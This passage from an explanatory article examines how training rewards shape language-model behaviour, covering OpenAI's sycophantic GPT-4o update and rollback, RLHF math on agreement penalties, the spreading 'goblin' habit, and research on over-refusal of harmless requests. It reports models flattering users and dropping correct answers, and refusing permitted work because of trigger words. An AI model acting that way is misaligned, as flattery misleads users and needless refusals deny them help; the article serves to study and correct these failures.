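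OpenAI established that it added the thumbs signal, that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, and that no test in its launch process specifically tracked sycophancy. It is less certain about the cause and calls its explanation an "early assessment". The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each may have contributed. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports a training run that removed only the thumbs signal, which would isolate its contribution.

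The explanation is arithmetically plausible. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and three changes each shift the total 0.4 points towards flattery. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.6 points. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before combining them, and each of the actual changes had looked beneficial on its own.

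### Why the tests passed

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

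The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The measures included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The training had rewarded the model partly for earning good ratings, so good ratings in the test were to be expected whether or not that reward had improved its advice.

The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not explicitly part of their testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI launched the model anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later said that this decision was wrong.

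By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about a day. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so it gives no further evidence about which of them was responsible.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (made-up facts) can now block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before launch, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes offer an early version to volunteers. These changes make OpenAI more likely to stop a bad model, but they don't fix the reward signal. For that, OpenAI promised only to refine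 its training techniques and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is much harder to measure than clicks.

### How a preference for agreement grows in training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences increases agreement with false beliefs. Take a prompt in which the user signals such a belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse it. With β as the weight on the KL term, define

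m₁ = average of e^(score / β) over the answers that agree

m₀ = average of e^(score / β) over the answers that correct the user

At the theoretical optimum of training, the share of agreeing answers becomes

p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree, every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correction scores 0. Training then raises the share that agree to 54% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 0.5. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, p is close to zero and a moderate bias in the reward raises agreement only slightly.

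The average score of each group reliably predicts which group training will favour only when optimisation is weak. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 4, for an average of 0.4. Under weak optimisation (β = 10), the share of agreeing answers falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. Under stronger optimisation (β = 1), it rises from 30% to 50% because training shifts towards the few agreeing answers that score 4, an effect that an audit of average scores would not reveal.

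The bias in the reward comes from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the judges' choices, the average reward gap between the two equals the average log-odds of judges picking the agreeing answer. A judge who picks it 60% of the time contributes log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4 points. A majority for agreement doesn't guarantee that the average reward favours it, because a few agreeing answers that judges almost always reject can outweigh many narrow wins.

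Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why judges might favour agreement. A supportive answer may feel better to read, or the judge may share the user's mistaken belief. They conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. They don't test this, but it is how thumbs ratings in ChatGPT work, since users rate the answers to their own prompts.

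The researchers added a user's wrong answer to factual questions. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers applied best-of-N selection to an ordinary model's answers, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others.

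This may be why preference training has mixed effects overall. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, using three different tests. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, but the rate of abandoning correct answers under pressure fell from 50.9% to 45.1%. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

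The three models are small, and other models wrote many of their example answers. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, those other models had been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from preferences. Their result also doesn't do much to explain why the GPT-4o update was more sycophantic than the version before it. But it does make it hard to treat human ratings as the general source of sycophancy.

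### The penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction to the reward from the same formulas:

corrected score = r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y) × F(x)

A is 1 if the answer endorses the user's stance and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if that stance is false and 0 otherwise. The required weight for a prompt is

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the first example above, λ is 1 and the share of agreeing answers returns from 54% to 30%. In the example with a few very high scores, λ is 0.85 at β = 1. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one this penalty produces is the closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that training would otherwise have produced. Calculating λ for every prompt would cost too much, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single λ for all prompts with a false stance.

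The penalty only stops training from adding sycophancy. If the starting model agrees with a false claim 70% of the time, the trained model can do so just as often without being penalised. Based on Yang and colleagues' evidence, this could leave most of the problem in place.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment to support the general approach. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to find markers of sycophancy inside a reward model. They subtracted the probe's output from the reward, which reduced sycophantic behaviour in several open models.

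### Can the penalty spare justified agreement?

In theory it can, because F is zero whenever the user is right, but in practice a developer has to estimate F. Suppose users are right in 80 of 100 prompts, and a detector of false claims misjudges one in ten true claims and one in ten false ones. It flags 18 of the 20 false claims and 8 of the 80 true ones. The model would then lose points for agreeing on those 26 prompts, even though agreeing was correct in nearly a third of them.

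A also needs a detector, which Shapira and colleagues expect to be unreliable under training. Users often imply a stance without stating it, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement. A policy that is rewarded for evading the detector may learn to endorse the user's stance in ways the detector misses.

The formula would not cover many of the answers that embarrassed OpenAI. Someone who is furious with a relative or wants to make a rash decision may not have said anything false. Encouraging them would still be poor judgement, which no value of F represents.

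A developer could drop F and penalise agreement in general, but this risks teaching the model to ignore users who are right. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured this side effect. They distinguish yielding, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects without offering any evidence, from updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after seeing a relevant reference note. They trained four open models on preference pairs, first to resist pressure only and then to resist pressure and accept evidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the changes in percentage points were:

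| Question set | Yielding, resistance only | Updating, resistance only | Yielding, joint training | Updating, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (checking claims) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (numerical reasoning) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

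Training for resistance alone seriously damaged the model's updating on EX-FEVER and damaged it somewhat on AQuA. On PopQA, the model improved at both resistance and updating, so the two aims don't always conflict. Joint training removed the losses in updating for this model, but it yielded more often on AQuA than before. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, updating on EX-FEVER fell by 24.3 points even with joint training. Qwen3-8B yielded less than the others to begin with, and training it for resistance made it yield more on all four sets. These experiments trained the policy directly on pairs, so they are only indirect evidence about a penalty in the reward. They do show that a model's sycophancy rate can fall while its updating gets worse.

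The choice of training examples explains part of the difficulty. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that a model learned to confirm users' wrong answers after training on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed the correct answer and the model confirmed it. "Agree with the user" and "agree with the user when the user is right" fit those examples equally well. A data set in which users are always wrong has the opposite problem, because "always disagree" would fit it perfectly. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) avoids this by making two preference pairs from each trivia question. In one, the user proposes a wrong answer and the preferred reply corrects it, and in the other, the user is right and the preferred reply agrees.

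Even methods designed for balance can still leave models rejecting some valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested its method on questions that the models had first got wrong. When the user then supplied a valid correction, the three trained models accepted it in 64.8%, 72.1% and 79.6% of cases. A developer who uses an agreement penalty therefore needs to report how often the model agrees with users who are wrong and how often it agrees with users who are right.

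### The goblin habit

The second incident did less harm, and OpenAI traced it further. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included in a check of the model's verbal habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but it was larger with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

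The increase was concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, whose system prompt asked for an enthusiastic mentor with a playful way of speaking. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in other responses (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

A ratio does not give the rate itself. If ChatGPT as a whole had used the word 3 times per 1,000 responses, for example, the rate would have been about 80 per 1,000 under Nerdy and 1 per 1,000 elsewhere. The concentration showed OpenAI where to look, but it doesn't prove that a reward was responsible. A prompt that asks for playful language will produce more mentions of goblins without any special training, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games.

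### What the audit measured

OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to audit outputs that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, the audit compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs containing neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to favour outputs with these words, scoring them higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

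Comparing outputs for the same task is a good precaution, because tasks that invite goblins might also happen to earn high scores. But the percentage shows only how often the difference was positive, so a dataset where outputs with goblins scored 0.01 points higher counts as much as one where they scored 2 points higher. OpenAI writes that the rewards for creature metaphors were "particularly high", but does not give the average difference, the spread or the number of datasets. If there were 21 datasets, 76.2% would mean 16 of them, and coin tosses would produce 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. With 420 datasets, the same percentage would be almost impossible by chance.

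The size of the difference greatly affects training. Suppose 0.1% of the starting model's answers to a prompt mention goblins, and β is 0.1. At the theoretical optimum, a bonus of 0.05 points would raise the share to 0.16%, which nobody would notice, while a bonus of 0.5 points would raise it to 13%. Either bonus could produce a positive result in 76.2% of datasets.

OpenAI also does not report using counterfactual pairs in the audit. An output that compares a software bug to a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. To test whether the word itself raised the score, OpenAI could have replaced the goblin with an equally playful image and scored the answer again, or used the double rewriting of Reber and colleagues.

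If the reward model was responding to playfulness, its individual scores may have been reasonable. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or charming. The problem is overuse across many answers, which a reward model that scores one answer at a time cannot detect.

### How the habit left its condition

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to outputs written under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of goblin mentions appeared in outputs written without it. To see whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. A fourfold increase, for example, would take a rate of 2% to 8% and a rate of 0.025% to 0.1%. The ratio between the two rates would stay the same, so the ratio of 78 is compatible with a habit that had spread everywhere.

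One policy produces the answers in all conditions, so an update that makes a word more probable under one prompt can make it more probable under others. OpenAI describes a second route, through the training data. It reuses some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some rewarded outputs that mention goblins become examples, the next round of training teaches the habit directly, and the model writes more outputs with goblins. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Yang and colleagues suspect that sycophancy may pass from one developer's models to another's by the same route.

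OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. It doesn't say how much of the spread came from each route.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested when a habit of this kind stays confined to the system prompt it was trained under. They fine-tuned small models on answers that always included the word "Goblin", each time under a different system prompt, and then counted how often the word appeared under other prompts. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" spread the habit widely, while training under some more unusual prompts largely confined it to those prompts. They repeated this with three other behaviours, for 120 trained models in all. The further a prompt moved the model's internal representation from its default state before fine-tuning, the more the habit stayed within that prompt. The correlation was 0.72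 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Earlier training also affected how closely the habit was tied to a prompt. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt and then trained it again under a system prompt, the gap between the rate under that prompt and the average rate elsewhere shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. This makes the loop at OpenAI look more serious, because fine-tuning examples without the Nerdy prompt would train the default behaviour directly. The comparison is loose, though, because these models learned from examples instead of a reward, and every example contained the word.

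### Removing the goblins by word

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Its prompt had produced most of the goblin mentions, and mentions dropped once it was gone. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured creatures, which stops training from encouraging new mentions. It filtered training data that contained creature words to keep old mentions out of the examples.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so retiring the Nerdy prompt could not undo what the model had already learned. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

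OpenAI had to search for the words to filter. Besides goblins and gremlins, it identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit. It also checked "frog" and found that most uses were legitimate. Suppose 1,000 training examples contain "frog" and 900 concern biology, cooking or children's stories. A filter that deleted all 1,000 would remove 900 useful examples along with 100 instances of the habit, and the model might get worse at answering questions about frogs. Filtering the other words has the same problem to a lesser degree, since people do ask about pigeons. OpenAI does not say whether its filter made exceptions.

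The temporary fix for GPT-5.5 in Codex was an instruction that made an exception for relevant mentions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as forbidding talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. A data filter could apply the same test by using a language model to judge whether the creature in each example is relevant. This would keep biology lessons but delete every creature metaphor, including the occasional one that readers enjoy. Since the problem was how often the metaphors appeared, a developer could instead remove just enough of them to make them about as common as they were before GPT-5.1.

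The instruction in Codex changes what the model writes but doesn't remove the learned habit. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references back.

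## Refusal training: harm, or words that go with harm

Matching on words does more damage in safety training than it did with the goblins, because a wrong match can make the model refuse to answer at all. A refusal is justified by the harm the answer would enable, which depends on what the answer would contain and what someone could do with it that they couldn't do otherwise. A question about how to kill a Python process contains an alarming verb, but the answer only explains how to stop a computer program.

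A typical safety training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Like a preference pair, it doesn't record the reason, so a model can learn to refuse requests that contain certain verbs or phrasings rather than requests that are harmful.

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, collected 340 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to destroy an inbox before Monday morning or strangle a tangle of Christmas lights. Four open models wholly or partly refused between about 4% and 27% of them. DeepSeek-R1 refused the fewest of these prompts and 81% of a separate set of harmful ones, while Qwen2-VL refused the most harmless prompts and 91% of the harmful ones. We would expect this pattern if models differed more in how readily they refuse than in how well they recognise harm, though four models are too few to establish a rule.

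### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tracked refusals while fine-tuning three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. After training, the two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful test prompts, but their refusal rate on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones rose above 20%. In the smallest model, the probability of a stock refusal reached about 10% during the early and middle stages of training even for ordinary prompts, such as a question about what happens when a hurricane forms.

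Their explanation uses gradients. For a given prompt, the gradient describes how to adjust each of the model's weights to make a particular output more likely. If two prompts call for similar adjustments, teaching the model to refuse one also teaches it to refuse the other. Approximately,

change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

where x is the training prompt, x′ is another prompt and K measures the overlap between their gradients. The calculation covers only the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether a refusal follows.

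Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The overlap between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high throughout training and hardly changed. Ordinary refusal training therefore attached refusals to a similarity already present after pretraining, when the model had only learned to predict text, and did not teach the model to tell the two groups apart.

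### Refusal triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the harmless parts of harmful requests that become associated with refusal. They call these parts, such as "create a video" and "Can you help me", refusal triggers. To extract them, they asked GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request without its harmful content, changing as little as possible. They then submitted the rewritten request to GPT-4o and repeated the process if it refused.

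GPT-4o also rephrased each trigger in three ways. The first version changed only the wording, the second could drop one element, and the third could drop several. Before safety training, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused under 4% of the original triggers. After training that gave harmful examples a weight of 0.2 and harmless ones 0.8, it refused 71% of the original triggers and 45% of the versions that could drop several elements.

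With Llama 2 and a different fine-tuning method, refusals fell from 67% to 32% over the same range. Part of that fall comes from the rewriting, since before this training Llama 2 refused 22% of the original triggers and only 3% of the most distant versions.

The researchers also tested whether the model refuses unrelated harmless queries more often when they are similar to a trigger. For each query in the Koala set, they found the 5 to 20 triggers with the most similar internal representations in the fine-tuned Llama 2. They measured cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, at the query's last token and averaged it over the layers from the fifteenth up. The queries the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered.

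This result doesn't show that the similarity caused the refusals. The model begins its answer from the representation of the last token, which may already encode the coming refusal. Refused queries would then resemble each other whatever the model's reason for refusing them. However, Lu and colleagues found the overlap in models that had not yet learned to refuse, which makes the causal explanation more plausible.

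### Using the triggers as counterexamples

Developers usually mix the harmful examples with a general instruction set so that the model keeps answering ordinary questions. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 examples from one such set, Alpaca, with only 248 harmless examples built from the triggers. For the uncensored Llama 3, the results in per cent were:

| Test | Before safety training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with triggers |
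|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses ordinary queries (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Refuses harmless look-alikes (OR-Bench, hard set) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Refuses school maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refuses database questions (SQL-1K) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Answers harmful requests (SorryBench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The triggers worked much better than a set about ninety times larger, but they did not undo all the damage. Although Xue and colleagues write that refusals fell below their starting level, in this experiment refusals stayed above that level on every test of harmless requests. The repair also increased answers to harmful SorryBench requests, from 1.4% to 8.0% with fine-tuning on examples and from 8.2% to 25.3% with reinforcement learning.

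They attribute the large gains on database questions to words like "drop" and "execute", which are ordinary database commands. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Alpaca-trained model also refused nearly all school maths problems, which contain few such words. The model may have learned to refuse nearly any prompt that didn't look like Alpaca's.

The counterexamples have to stay close to the harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues built them from the two more distant versions of the triggers, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55% with one and 60% with the other, while harmful answers on SorryBench fell to about 4%. As with Moya and colleagues' ties, the useful examples keep the same surface features but lack the harm.

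The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Like the refusals it measures, this method has the weakness of responding to words rather than meaning, so it counts an evasive answer without an apology as compliance. Such errors are unlikely to explain the very large differences in the table, but they could explain the smaller ones.

### The stock opening of a refusal

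The form of the refusal matters as well. Most refusals in safety datasets open with a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then give a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the two. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only how the model was supposed to respond to the harmful requests. These are the percentages of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B then answered:

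| Content of the training refusals | Harmless look-alikes (XSTest) | Harmless look-alikes (OKTest) | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Statement only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Reason only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

Dropping the statement nearly doubled the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered. Moving it to the end of the refusal raised the share from 39% to 60%, about two-thirds of that gain. Reasons that named the act and its risk worked better than general remarks about "such a request". Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, with a larger loss of safety. With specific reasons and no statement, it answered 83% and 85% of the harmless prompts, but the share of harmful prompts it answered rose from at most 1% to 6% and 8%.

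These refusals seem to result more from the fixed wording of the opening than from its meaning. When Kim and Kim replaced the apology with "Thank you for asking!", the model still answered only 44% and 46% of the harmless prompts. With fifteen differently worded refusal statements, it answered more, 55% on both sets. If every response to a harmful request starts with the same words, the model can learn to produce those words from a few cues in the prompt, and the rest of the refusal follows.

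The researchers tested this with five keywords: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. They took refusals that contained only reasons and added the stock statement only where the request contained one chosen keyword, in about 51 of the 256 examples. The resulting model answered fewer harmless questions containing that keyword. For "shoot", the share answered fell from 88% to 72%, while it stayed between 88% and 90% when the statement was paired with any other keyword.

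The requests and reasons were the same in every version, so this is good evidence that training can attach a refusal to a word. Some of the effects are small, though. Each test had 50 questions, so the fall for "kill" from 82% to 76% is a difference of three questions. The effect also sometimes spread to other words. Answers to questions about money fell from 60% to 36% when the statement was paired with "money", but they also fell to 42% when it was paired with any of the other four words.

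### Separating look-alikes before refusal training

Lu and colleagues' repair, contrastive refinement, adds a training stage before ordinary refusal training. This stage uses 250 harmless look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts to adjust the model's internal representations at a middle layer. It pulls the representations of prompts from the same group together and pushes those from different groups apart, with the strongest push on the pairs that are hardest to distinguish. The later layers stay fixed. Because harmful prompts and look-alikes then overlap less, refusals should spread less to the look-alikes during refusal training.

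The mathematical argument for the method is weaker than the paper suggests. It shows that K cannot exceed a quantity that depends on the similarity of the two representations, plus a small remainder, but lowering this upper bound does not guarantee that K falls. However, the researchers also estimated K after the contrastive stage and found that the overlap between harmful prompts and look-alikes had dropped substantially.

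On OR-Bench, which was not used in training, the repair raised the share of look-alikes answered from 59% to 85% for Llama-3-8B and from 34% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B. The rate of safe responses to harmful prompts fell by only one or two percentage points. But Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%, and a language model judge preferred the repaired model's answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained model in only 46% of comparisons.

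Simply adding the look-alikes to the fine-tuning data did much less. Llama's rate on OR-Bench stayed at 59%, and Qwen's rose to 53%. Xue and colleagues also added their 248 counterexamples as ordinary training data, but these may have worked because they came from the requests the model was learning to refuse and were the only harmless data in the mix. Lu and colleagues' look-alikes came from a separate collection and made up about 1% of the data.

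### A learned cost and its multiplier

The methods described so far mostly train the policy on example answers. *Safe RLHF* instead learned a penalty for harm. Its annotators marked an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. A single ranking would have hidden the conflict between these two goals, since refusing a dangerous request can be both the safest response and the least helpful.

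The cost model C learns from the harmlessness data by minimising, for each pair,

−log σ( C(worse) − C(better) ) − log σ( s₁ × C(worse) ) − log σ( s₂ × C(better) )

Here "worse" means more harmful, and each s is +1 if annotators labelled that answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with cost in place of reward. The other two terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. The cost therefore has a meaningful zero point, unlike an ordinary preference score.

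The policy then maximises reward under the limit on average cost described earlier. A constant d sets how strict the limit is, and the average cost plus d must not exceed zero. Training adjusts the policy to increase

average reward − λ × (average cost + d)

and raises the multiplier λ while the average cost is over the limit. *Safe RLHF* starts from a stricter goal, a limit on every single answer, but gives it up as too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. An average can conceal a dangerous answer. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero.

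Later work has tightened the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* summarises two such methods. HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. Neither constraint can correct a cost model that responds to the wrong feature.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives evidence that the original cost model penalized words that go with harm rather than harm itself. A reply telling a novelist that a character would need a lockpick or a locksmith scored 0.80, well into the unsafe range above zero. A reply that refused an illegal request scored 0.70, apparently because it called the request "dangerous and unethical". These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the error is, but they suggest that a policy trained with such a cost model would learn to leave the reasons out of its refusals. That would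 be unfortunate, because Kim and Kim found that specific reasons help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also argues that comparing two harmless answers can push the score of one above zero, because k answers produce k(k − 1)/2 pairs but only k safety labels. Five answers, for example, give ten pairs and five labels. The argument assumes that each label enters the loss once. In the loss above, every pair adds two label terms, so the number of label terms grows with the number of pairs. The argument therefore does not apply in that form, and the evidence about keywords is the stronger criticism.

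### Why a larger multiplier adds wrong refusals

Suppose that a refusal has a reward and a cost of zero. The policy then does best to refuse whenever λ times the cost of answering exceeds the reward for answering. In this invented example, the cost model responds partly to harm and partly to alarming words:

| Request | Reward for answering | Cost score | Policy refuses once λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
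| Harmful, in the usual words | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| How to kill a Python process | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| How to shoot a portrait at dusk | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Harmful, in neutral words | 3 | 0.2 | 15 |

At λ = 2, the policy refuses only the first request, and that refusal is correct. Raising λ to 5 adds two wrong refusals and prevents no further harm. Refusing the last request requires a λ above 15, at which point the policy also refuses every harmless request whose cost score is more than a fifteenth of its reward. If the cost model responded only to harm, harmless answers would have a cost of zero or less, and no value of λ would make refusing them worthwhile.

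The trigger-word detector in the earlier example had a single threshold. With graded penalties, the same problem appears gradually, so a developer who raises λ in small steps may see a few more refusals each time and mistake them for caution.

Automatic adjustment can make this worse. If answers about Python and photography receive high cost scores, they help keep the average above the limit. Training then raises λ until the policy refuses those questions. This lowers the average cost, even if the policy gives just as many harmful answers as before. *Safe RLHF* warns against over-optimising for harmlessness and relies on the moving multiplier to keep the balance. But the multiplier balances helpfulness against the cost score, so a harmless answer with a high score affects it in the same way as a harmful answer with that score.

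### Judging the answer instead of the request

For GPT-5, OpenAI switched from judging the safety of the request to judging the safety of the output. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that refusal training treats each request as either safe to answer fully or unsafe to answer at all. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained that way, answered one request for technical figures and refused another for the same figures because it sounded more suspicious, although the tone of a question doesn't change whether the answer would enable harm.

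Safe-completion training starts with examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that withholds risky detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each response from 0 to 1. One score, s, measures compliance with OpenAI's safety policy, and the other, h, measures helpfulness. The reward is their product:

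r = h × s

A response can get a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's wider interests through safe alternatives and a clear explanation. If a full but seriously unsafe answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a safe general answer has h = 0.6 and s = 1, their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. A bare refusal therefore gets little reward even when answering in full would be wrong, and a needless refusal of the Python question loses almost all of the reward.

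Multiplication removes the need to choose λ, but it still fixes how much helpfulness can make up for lower safety. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, while a fully safe answer with h = 0.4 gets only 0.4. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the safety model scores minor violations. That model is also learned, and the formula doesn't prevent it from responding to words associated with harm rather than to harm itself.

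The judgement still depends partly on the request. OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing depends on whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, so it allows general information that the old policy would have prohibited. But if a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should decline to give even general information.

OpenAI compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal acts. Among responses that the automatic grader judged safe, those from the safe-completion version scored a little higher for helpfulness on benign and unclear prompts, and more than 1 point higher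 on a four-point scale on malicious ones.

That last gain is less impressive than it looks, because a bare refusal scores lowest on the scale by definition, while a refusal with some safety advice scores 2. The smaller gain on benign prompts is the one relevant to over-refusal.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour:

| Comparison | Judged safe (refusal training) | Judged safe (safe completion) | Wins on helpfulness (refusal training) | Wins on helpfulness (safe completion) |
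|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the better evidence, since o3 and GPT-5 Thinking also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. Yuan and colleagues treat the safety scores of the two controlled models as equal, but one model is clearly more helpful. The share of responses that reviewers rated plainly unsafe, the lowest of four grades, was a third lower for the more helpful model in the controlled pair, and half as large for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3.

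### Separate rewards for the reasoning and the answer

Models such as GPT-5 Thinking reason in writing before they answer, which could help them tell whether an alarming request is harmless. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) argues that this reasoning often just confirms a decision the model has already made. In four open models, the reasoning on 1,000 harmful prompts rarely explored the harmful reading, and when it did, the final answer tended to become more harmful.

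Their remedy rewards the two parts for opposite things. On harmful prompts, the reasoning earns more for engaging with the harmful content of the request, and the answer earns more for being safe. OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier of harmful text, scores both:

reward for the reasoning = the smaller of its harm score and 0.3

reward for the answer = 1 − its harm score

The cap of 0.3 removes the incentive for extreme content. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of two helpfulness scores, one from a Skywork reward model and one from GPT-5-mini. These prompts keep the policy from learning to refuse everything, since on harmful prompts a bare refusal earns the maximum score for the answer.

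The first version, which added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole output, failed. The answers soon became as safe as they could be, while the reasoning kept getting more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful. Next, Kim and Kumar skipped outputs whose answers already had the maximum safety score, but then the reasoning became less harmful, the opposite of what they wanted. The version that worked gave the reasoning tokens only the reasoning reward and the answer tokens only the answer reward.

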